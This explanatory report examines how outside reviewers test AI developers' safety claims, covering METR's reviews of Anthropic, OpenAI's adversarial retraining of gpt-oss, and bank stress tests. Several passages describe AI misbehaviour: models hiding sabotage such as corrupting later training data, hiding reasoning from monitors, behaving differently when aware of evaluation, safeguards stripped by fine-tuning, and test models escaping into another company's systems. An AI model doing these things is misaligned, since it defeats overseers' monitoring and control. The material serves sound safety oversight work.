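The reviewer's estimate has fallen from 5 percent to about 2 percent. But if a dangerous model's danger would become apparent in only one week out of fifty, the same calculation gives 4.6 percent, so the four weeks provide almost no evidence.

Sabotage is closer to the second case. A model hiding bad goals would try not to cause visible incidents, and some of the routes in Anthropic's report, such as corrupting a later model's training data, might do no visible harm for a long time. Ordinary faults can also go unnoticed, as an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers did. A few weeks without visible incidents are therefore weak evidence against sabotage, although they help rule out an openly reckless model.

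Automated research is closer to the first case. If Opus 4.6 could have taken over most of the work in a scientific field, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so. Months without such reports are fairly good evidence that it could not, so METR had better grounds for relying on them in May than it had in March. In both cases, though, the evidence came from releasing the model to the public, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to release it.

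### Assumptions that newer models have weakened

METR accepted several gaps in the 2025 argument because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough for them to matter much. Tests of later models have made two of those gaps more serious. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some were weakening faster than its researchers had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

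One such property is that models have to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult. According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps, even when the problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

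In 2025 Anthropic claimed only that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR complained that Anthropic didn't say how complex a task had to be, and graded this as a minor issue. That question matters much more for a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything. It has also become harder for a developer to confirm the third item on METR's checklist, which concerns complex reasoning that nobody can see. Skill at competition problems doesn't show that a model can plan sabotage unseen, and AISI's figures in minutes are estimates of difficulty. But Anthropic could no longer justify its 2025 claim by pointing to Opus 4's limits.

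The other weakened assumption is that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. In 96 percent of runs of one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise, so this figure alone does not show that the results were wrong.

Anthropic's own audits of the same model come closer to measuring the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the audit transcripts contained signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema found almost nothing in Anthropic's published results about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reviewer can't tell whether to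 discount the good results slightly or ignore them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also intends to keep separate lines of argument so that its case does not depend on behavioural tests alone. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI sees no sign of these trends reversing on their own.

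METR's May objection, that research could speed up well before full automation, also became more concrete. By November, METR had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

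For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. This was much more than Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined the August report's section on misaligned behaviour using only the internal report. But the public could check less of METR's newer work. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

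## Testing whether the assumed worst case is severe enough

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR mainly examined whether the evidence supported the company's conclusions. A plan can also fail because its assumed worst case is too mild. OpenAI asked outsiders to help it guard against this in 2025, before it released its gpt-oss-120b model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run or alter it on their own computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI could return to an earlier version when an update went wrong. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer has almost no way to respond to an emergency after such a release, so the plan's worst-case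 assumption has to be right at the start.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how often their models refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures the wrong thing, because a determined attacker would retrain the model first. OpenAI's researchers therefore did the retraining themselves. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

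OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It then used its own best training methods on the model, which few attackers could match. If OpenAI couldn't push the model past a danger threshold, an attacker with less money and skill shouldn't be able to either. This reasoning lets a developer estimate an upper bound on what many attackers could do, without predicting how each of them would act.

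The threshold was "High", the level at which OpenAI thinks a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI had judged an earlier model, o3, to be below it. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It did no better than o3 on any cybersecurity test, and no model could complete a simulated attack on a computer network unaided. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

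OpenAI's assumption about safeguards was about as severe as possible, since it treated the model's refusals as gone. Its assumption about how capable an attacker could make the model was less secure, because it depended on how hard OpenAI had tried to raise the model's capabilities itself. In the model card, OpenAI describes its biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but says its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, because better methods could raise the scores substantially. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have fallen short of the maximum, since their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) gives another reason for caution, reporting that even small computing budgets considerably improved an AI agent's performance. OpenAI's result is therefore an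 upper bound only for attackers who would do no better than OpenAI did.

### What the reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received unpublished details of the training and a draft of the paper, and could question its authors for an hour. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain.

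METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR counted eight in its table and considered one more partly addressed.

METR's most useful contribution was to notice how much could depend on a single test. The earlier model o3 had outscored experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception tested the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures, so it seemed especially likely to decide whether OpenAI would rate a model High. METR asked OpenAI to check that test and to train the model on similar material. OpenAI switched to a corrected version, reran all the models and added the training data. The retrained model still scored below the experts. OpenAI's conclusion is more credible because METR's requests made it harder to reach.

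The three reviewers together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. It declined, for example, to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from extending it to all of them.

METR also asked how OpenAI decides whether to classify a model as High. The company first described a "holistic process", then said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it set them. The reviewers could suggest ways to raise the model's scores, but they couldn't tell how close those scores were to the thresholds.

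### What "worst case" meant under these limits

In practice, the worst case was the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could produce in two fields with mid-2025 methods. OpenAI was standing in for an attacker with a budget in the millions. Testing this version was much more severe than testing the model as released, but it left out some plausible events.

Limiting the attacker's budget is reasonable, because someone who can afford to build an equally capable model gains little from downloading one. But building such a model costs far more than the few million dollars OpenAI assumed, so the assumption leaves out attackers with budgets in between. METR gives the example, which was out of scope, of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. The start-up might have no harmful purpose, but an attacker could use its work for free. Casper and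 colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution. The relevant budget is therefore the most that anyone will spend on modifying the model before sharing it, which could be much more than the attacker's own.

The 14-day limit also restricted the review by excluding any recommendation that would take longer to carry out, however important it was. A problem that took experts two months to investigate would have been out of scope. Such a limit is easier to defend for a model that the company can withdraw later. METR had to choose urgent recommendations that would fit the limit, so it is not reassuring that OpenAI could address them in time.

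METR was not asked whether releasing gpt-oss was a good idea. OpenAI considered part of that question by comparing gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download. At first it mainly compared gpt-oss with a model from DeepSeek, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work. After adding them, OpenAI concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It hadn't retrained any of these rivals, so it probably underestimated their worst cases, which strengthens its conclusion.

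The weakness of such comparisons is that every developer can make the same argument in turn. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them being a clear advance. If each new model were 5 percent more capable than the best one already available, 15 releases would more than double the level:

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

A reviewer should therefore ask for an absolute limit as well as a comparison, as Wallace and colleagues also recommend.

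### Allowing for a flawed argument

A reviewer may accept every scenario in a plan and still suspect that the analysis contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A mean that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". When experts state a risk, they are giving P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The rest of the formula adds the risk of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

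Take a report that puts the risk at 1 in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, the total is:

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

That is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their analysis until the stated risk was 1 in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would lower the total to about 6 in a million.

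A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. The experts who wrote it missed that nobody could have observed the opposite, because people exist only where their planet has survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. The corrected argument still gave a very low risk.

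The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. Changing it from 1 percent to 10 percent raises the total from 11 to about 101 in a million, while changing it to 0.1 percent lowers the total to about 2 in a million. Nobody can measure this number, so the total is only a rough guide, but the formula is still useful for exposing false precision. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the physics would be so much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ that the quoted figure hardly affects the total.

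A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but a stated risk of 1 in a million has very little room to fall. For the same reason, the correction makes almost no difference to a stated risk of 10 percent.

A second argument that reaches the same conclusion independently can guard against a flaw in the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. OpenAI gave two arguments for releasing gpt-oss, that the retrained model stayed below its High capability threshold and that it added little to existing open models. But it based both largely on the same tests, most of which used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. If those tests missed something important, both arguments would be weaker, so the second adds less assurance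 than an independent argument would.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers rely on the same multiplication when they combine safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes "defense in depth", in which several layers of protection back each other up. If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, and their failures are independent, they all fail together once in a million times:

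0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5 percent of failures come from a common cause, like the tsunami at Fukushima, that disables all three. The chance of losing everything is then the chance of a shared failure plus the chance of three separate ones:

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0005

That is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the planners' figure. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change that risk, but one that also failed 1 time in 100 and was unaffected by the shared cause would reduce it to about 1 in 200,000.

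Engineers call this calculation the beta factor model. In a handbook for its risk analysts, the US nuclear regulator suggests that the model can be useful when information about shared, or common-cause, failures is scarce. For its own models of power plants, the regulator uses a more detailed method that also counts events that disable only some of the components. It can draw on decades of records, including 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021.

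AI developers have no comparable records, and the 5 percent is only an illustration. A reviewer can avoid guessing the number by working backwards from what the plan needs. If the three safeguards can all fail together at most once in 100,000 times, only about 1 failure in 1,000 can have a shared cause. The planners would then have to explain why they believe shared causes are that rare.

Reactor analysts look for shared causes of failure in the design, maintenance, surroundings and conditions of use of equipment. A reviewer at an AI company could ask whether the company's filters were trained on the same examples, whether one faulty update could reach all of them, and whether the same few people respond to every alarm. Safeguards that look different can still fail for the same reason. In 1998 the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had some pumps driven by electric motors and others by a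 turbine, so that a fault in one kind of drive would not stop them all, but pumps of both types failed because of problems with their packing, the material that seals the shaft.

When one safeguard fails, showing that the others still work is weak evidence that they don't share its weakness. The NRC tells its analysts not to lower their estimate of common-cause risk because of such a check. If only 5 percent of failures are shared, the other safeguards will pass the check 19 times out of 20 even though the shared weakness is real.

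Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended to see whether they had the same weaknesses. They considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The cheap techniques that fit easily into current training shared almost all of these weaknesses. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than on measured failures. But a reviewer could compare a plan's safeguards in the same way, using a table with a row for each safeguard and a column for each threat, to look for a threat that would defeat all of them.

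An open-weight release is an extreme case because the company's filters, account checks and monitoring no longer apply once someone downloads the model. OpenAI was right not to rely on any of these safeguards when it tested gpt-oss.

### When to stop making it worse

A reviewer can always make a worst case worse by giving the attacker ten times as much money or assuming that one more safeguard fails. If the reviewer keeps doing this, every plan will eventually fail, and the developer won't learn which plans are better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this problem called "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities matter, a person could block almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer about AI as a whole, but it doesn't help a reviewer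 with one particular scenario, which may be very unlikely.

Assuming a more severe worst case can make a plan more dangerous. In the American nuclear war plan of 1960, for example, the extra weapons added to allow for worse conditions raised the likely death toll. Bank supervisors settle much of the argument over how severe a stress scenario should be by setting the scenarios themselves, but reviewers of AI developers usually have to justify the level of severity they choose.

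One reason to stop looking for a more severe scenario is that nobody can describe how it would happen. Ord and colleagues consider the claim that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can rule this out, but with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A reviewer who proposes a more severe scenario should likewise be able to give a threat model for it, which is easy to do for METR's start-up.

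A lack of precedent is a much poorer reason. TEPCO's managers used it to discount their own engineers' tsunami estimate.

Reviewers may also have reason to stop adding scenarios because each one takes experts' time and may delay a useful product. The stakes determine how much effort is reasonable. An extra 1 in a million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which justifies a great deal of work, while the same extra chance of a house fire justifies almost none. Worst-case tests can also cause harm. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that OpenAI was testing models with reduced refusals in 2026 when they got out of the test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A reviewer who asks for a more dangerous version of a model should therefore also ask where the developer will keep it.

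But cost is the easiest of these reasons to abuse, because the developer usually decides what counts as too expensive. If reviewers stop for lack of time or money, the developer should record which scenarios they did not test. Otherwise readers may assume that the untested scenarios are not a problem.

The most useful test is whether a worse scenario would change the decision. If a plan fails under a plausible scenario, the developer needs to fix it before anyone tries a harsher one. The invented shutdown plan failed when the authorised person took six hours to answer the phone, so there was no need to test a delay of a week. Reviewers can also stop increasing the severity if the plan would survive every plausible increase. The difficult cases are those in between, where the decision depends on how severe the assumed scenario is.

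Ord and colleagues show how to handle these by finding the point at which the decision would change. They imagine that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, when a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The chance of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as the collider's safety case were seriously flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent:

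0.00000015 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.0015

People can use this result without knowing the true figure. They only have to ask whether anyone has a good reason to believe the figure is below 0.15 percent, and Ord and colleagues thought nobody had yet given one.

METR could not do the same for gpt-oss because OpenAI kept its thresholds secret, so the reviewers also could not judge whether the tests had gone far enough. Wallace and colleagues had tried several other ways to raise the model's cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four percentage points. That would be a good reason to stop looking if the model was 20 points below the relevant threshold, but if it was only three points below, the reviewers should have asked for more time.

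A decision to stop can also become outdated. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be well below "High" in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at "Critical", the level above "High". People who want to retrain gpt-oss may now be able to get help from much more capable models than OpenAI had when it tested the attack. A developer can repeat the test on a model it hosts on its own servers and withdraw the model if the result has changed. OpenAI can also repeat the test on gpt-oss, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

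## How bank supervisors test stress scenarios and wind-down plans

OpenAI rejected half of the recommendations from the outside reviewers of gpt-oss, as it was free to do. Large American banks have less choice. Their supervisor, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), sets the severity of a hypothetical recession, estimates how it would affect each bank, and normally requires the bank to hold capital based on that estimate. Together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, it also reviews the biggest banks' plans for their own failure and can reject them.

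### A supervisory stress test, step by step

The test checks whether a bank has enough *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Supervisors measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily.

The Federal Reserve first specifies a severe event, called a stress scenario. For 2026, it told 32 banks to assume a global recession in which US unemployment peaks at 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). Unemployment has to reach at least 10 percent in every year's scenario, even if the economy is booming. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to lead its bank supervision, explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that borrowers look safer in good times than they turn out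 to be in a recession.

Each bank then gives the Federal Reserve detailed data about its loans and investments, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate most of the losses. The bank therefore doesn't choose the scenario or the method for estimating those losses.

Since 2020 the result has determined how much extra capital a bank must hold, known as its stress capital buffer. Suppose a bank starts with capital of 12 percent, would fall to 9 percent at the worst point of the scenario, and plans to pay dividends worth 0.5 percent over a year. Its buffer in percentage points is:

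(12 − 9) + 0.5 = 3.5

The bank must hold this 3.5 percent on top of a minimum of 4.5 percent, for a total of 8 percent before other surcharges. If its capital drops below that total, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

Failing a stress test used to have more dramatic consequences. In the first test, in 2009, supervisors told 10 of 19 institutions to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of the ten raised it privately within six months. The government had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, so supervisors could publish bad results without starting a panic. From 2011 the Federal Reserve could also block a bank's payouts to shareholders if its capital fell short in the test or its planning was poor.

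Barr, who helped create the stress tests, credits them with helping large banks raise their capital from roughly 5 percent to 12 percent or more since the financial crisis. Other capital rules became stricter over the same period, so the tests' separate effect is hard to measure.

A pass is also hard to interpret. In the Federal Reserve's (2026) June results, all 32 banks stayed above the minimum capital requirement despite $708 billion in hypothetical loan losses. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, the smallest decline since the 2020 reform. The Federal Reserve called the scenario about as severe as the previous one, while Barr had placed the proposed version at the mild end of past tests. The test also leaves out contagion, in which several large banks get into trouble together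 and worsen each other's losses.

### Starting from the failure

An ordinary stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a particular recession. A *reverse stress test* assumes the bank has failed and works backwards to what could have caused it, as a premortem does for a project. British regulators began requiring banks to run reverse stress tests after the 2008 crisis.

The invented bank above can lose 7.5 points of capital before it reaches the basic minimum. If every 10 percent fall in house prices costs it 1.5 points, it would take a 50 percent fall to get there:

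7.5 ÷ 1.5 = 5

That is much worse than the official scenario, but the people running the test must still look for other ways the bank could fail. Suppose the bank can raise enough cash in a day to repay only a quarter of its deposits. If customers ask for a third of their money in one morning, it will have to close, even with plenty of capital. A recession scenario built to measure loan losses would not reveal this.

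The same reasoning underlies the earlier table of the shutdown plan's assumptions, which lists the delay at which each one would cause a failure. A bank usually carries out its own reverse test because it knows its weak points, but an outsider still has to check the answer, because the bank could choose an implausible cause, such as a meteorite, and stop there. A supervisor should ask for the most plausible route to failure and for evidence that no likelier one exists.

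### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

Congress created the companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support the American mortgage market. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade designing a stress test for them, which came into force in 2002. Three prominent economists concluded, in a paper that Fannie Mae published, that a company meeting the standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

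Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in use. In early 2008, with house prices already falling, the test still indicated that they could withstand ten years of stress. The government took them over that September and eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, reconstructs the part of the stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. Their regulator, OFHEO, used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers would default, and it never updated those estimates. In the old data, someone who borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's price was about four times as likely to default as someone who borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Actual defaults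 during the crisis were four to five times what OFHEO's model predicted.

The researchers then asked what the test would have shown if OFHEO had maintained it. The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45 percent of the loans they guaranteed.

| Version of the model | Estimated loss at the time of the takeover | When the loss passed 0.45 percent |
|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | 0.51 percent | Third quarter of 2008 |
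| Updated every quarter | 1.7 percent | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with added data such as credit scores and local unemployment | 3.7 percent | Near the end of 2007 |

Updating the model would therefore have given less than a year's warning. The house-price scenario explains much of the remaining delay. OFHEO copied prices from one southern region between 1984 and 1993, so prices in the test rose by 2 percent over the first ten quarters before falling 11 percent from their peak. In the real crash, they fell by 18 percent. With the real price path and the fullest model, estimated losses would have passed the minimum about two years before the takeover.

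Frame and colleagues criticise OFHEO's scenario for starting with two and a half years of rising house prices, because new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. They don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee an 18 percent fall in prices, which had no precedent in the national figures. But even a reader with no knowledge of housing finance could have asked why a worst case began with rising prices.

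The test also assumed that the companies would take on no new loans. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 couldn't include them. Congress's auditors had advised against adding future loans because any estimate of them would be speculative. They were right about that, but leaving the loans out amounted to assuming that they would do no harm.

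### Which living wills the agencies rejected

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks to write *living wills*, contingency plans for winding themselves down through bankruptcy without damaging the financial system. Supervisors review the assumptions in these plans directly.

In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced their verdicts on the resolution plans of eight of the biggest banks (*Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). They jointly found five plans not credible or unlikely to allow an orderly bankruptcy. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Only Citigroup's plan satisfied both, though it still had shortcomings to fix. Two expert reviewers applying the same legal standard had reached different verdicts on two of the eight plans. Sanctions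 require a joint finding, so disagreement had mattered more in 2014, when the FDIC was ready to reject several plans and the Federal Reserve was not, according to American Banker's *Megabanks bomb living will tests*.

The table lists one main fault in each of the five rejected plans, simplified from the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*.

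| Bank | What the plan took for granted | What the bank had to do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | It could move cash to whichever subsidiary needed it | Measure each subsidiary's needs separately |
| Bank of America | Leaders would send money to subsidiaries and file for bankruptcy in time | Plan how defined triggers would prompt those steps |
| State Street | Its subsidiaries would have enough capital during the wind-down | Project capital that met a stricter standard |
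| Bank of New York Mellon | A temporary "bridge bank" could take over its business | Resolve three specific concerns or choose another strategy |
| Wells Fargo | It could split off and sell regional parts of the bank | Show in detail how each region could be separated |

Wells Fargo's plan also contained errors serious enough to make the agencies doubt that the bank was prepared at all. Like the walruses in BP's oil spill plan, these careless mistakes suggested that nobody had checked the rest of the plan.

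The JPMorgan case shows most clearly how a reviewer tests an assumption. In their letter to the bank, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) pointed out that the parent company planned to withdraw cash from a foreign branch shortly before bankruptcy. In a crisis, the authorities in that country might keep the money there to protect local customers, a practice called ring-fencing, and the parent might then be unable to rescue its other subsidiaries.

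Suppose one subsidiary has $10 billion more than it needs, while two others are short by $6 billion and $4 billion. If cash moves freely, the group needs nothing extra:

10 − 6 − 4 = 0

The agencies told JPMorgan not to assume that one subsidiary's surplus could cover another's shortfall. On that basis, the group has to find the full amount of the shortfalls:

6 + 4 = 10

The bank's total cash is the same in both calculations, which differ only in whether someone else can stop the bank from moving the money. The agencies removed the sums and the branch's location from the published letter, but readers can still follow the objection.

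The five banks had until 1 October 2016 to fix their plans. If they missed the deadline, the agencies could demand more capital or restrict their growth, and could eventually force them to sell parts of the business. In December the agencies accepted four of the revised plans but found that Wells Fargo's still had two deficiencies, as Finadium's *Fed and FDIC approve resolution plans* reported. The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new foreign banks or buying non-bank companies until it fixed the deficiencies.

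The review led JPMorgan Chase to change its structure and funding as well as its documents. The bank later reported that it had set up an intermediate holding company, signed a secured agreement to support its subsidiaries, and placed money in them in advance. These steps would make it less dependent on moving cash during a crisis.

### What the 2023 failures added

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Together, these withdrawals would have been about 85 percent of its deposits.

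The bank had not yet undergone the Federal Reserve's stress test, but the test might not have helped. The severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 combined a recession with low or falling interest rates, while the bank was hurt by rising rates. A reverse stress test, which asks what could make a bank fail, might have done better, because a run is an obvious danger for a bank with so many uninsured deposits.

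When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it was too small to need a living will under the rules then in force. It had filed its first plan of a different type, a wind-down plan with the FDIC, only three months earlier. The FDIC couldn't find a buyer over the first weekend, and the government guaranteed all deposits, including uninsured ones. Any plan that allowed weeks to prepare a sale would have been too slow, because the bank was losing most of its deposits in two days.

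Authorities may also decide not to use a plan they have prepared. Swiss authorities had prepared for years to wind down Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks. When it neared collapse the same month, they instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees. The finance minister said afterwards that following the emergency plan could have set off an international financial crisis. The plan's weakest assumption was therefore that the people in charge would be willing to use it. The invented shutdown plan similarly depended on the authorised person agreeing to a shutdown.

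Neither case shows whether the 2016 living wills would work. None of the eight American banks has failed since, so supervisors have judged those plans without ever seeing one carried out.

### Should supervisors publish the test?

Bank associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that it should publish drafts of its stress-test models and scenarios for comment. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to do so in October 2025.

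Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as head of supervision, argued for the change in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). She said that banks' requirements swung from year to year, based on models the banks couldn't fully see, and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. She expected public criticism to make the models more reliable. The banks that had sued said anyone would be able to review the models, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which belongs to one of the associations involved.

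Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, made ten objections. The main ones were that:

- banks would move into whatever assets the published models treated too kindly, perhaps all into the same ones
- they would complain about models that were too harsh and keep quiet about those that were too lenient, so that requirements could only fall
- a yearly round of comments would make the models slow to change
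- banks would neglect their own ways of assessing risk and copy the Federal Reserve's, creating a "model monoculture"

Barr added that the Federal Reserve could never take the details back. He said three of the proposed model changes would have raised banks' projected capital in recent tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. According to the proposal, a fourth change would largely offset this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

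Banks had gamed the test before. In the late 2010s, some bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. On paper, the contracts saved some banks billions of dollars, but in a real downturn they would have become too expensive to renew. This supports Barr's fear, but the banks gamed the test without seeing the full models, and supervisors eventually noticed.

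The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test is the strongest evidence for his view. The law required OFHEO to publish enough for anyone to reproduce the results, and the agency published every equation. Frame and colleagues think this helped keep the model from being updated, because any improvement meant changing a formal rule. But OFHEO was also weak. It depended on Congress for its budget, and the two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. A stronger supervisor might have published its model and still kept it up to date. Publication also allowed Frame and colleagues to work out what had gone wrong, although only after the companies had lost the money.

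In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze banks' existing buffers until 2027, so the 2026 test had no effect on requirements. Barr (2026) said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening. The Federal Reserve (2026) completed the reform on 30 September. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6 to 1.

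The Federal Reserve will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that from 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, and that it expects the whole reform to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their total. Averaging makes planning easier for banks, but a newly discovered danger will count for only half at first. The reform also makes one part of the test harder to prepare for, because banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count.

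### What AI developers could borrow

The division of work between supervisor and bank is the easiest thing to copy. OpenAI chose the attacker's budget, ran the tests and kept its danger thresholds private. Under an arrangement like the Federal Reserve's, an outside reviewer would write the scenario, the developer would supply the data, and the reviewer would calculate the result or at least set the rules for calculating it. The reviewer could also give several developers the same scenario, which would make their results comparable.

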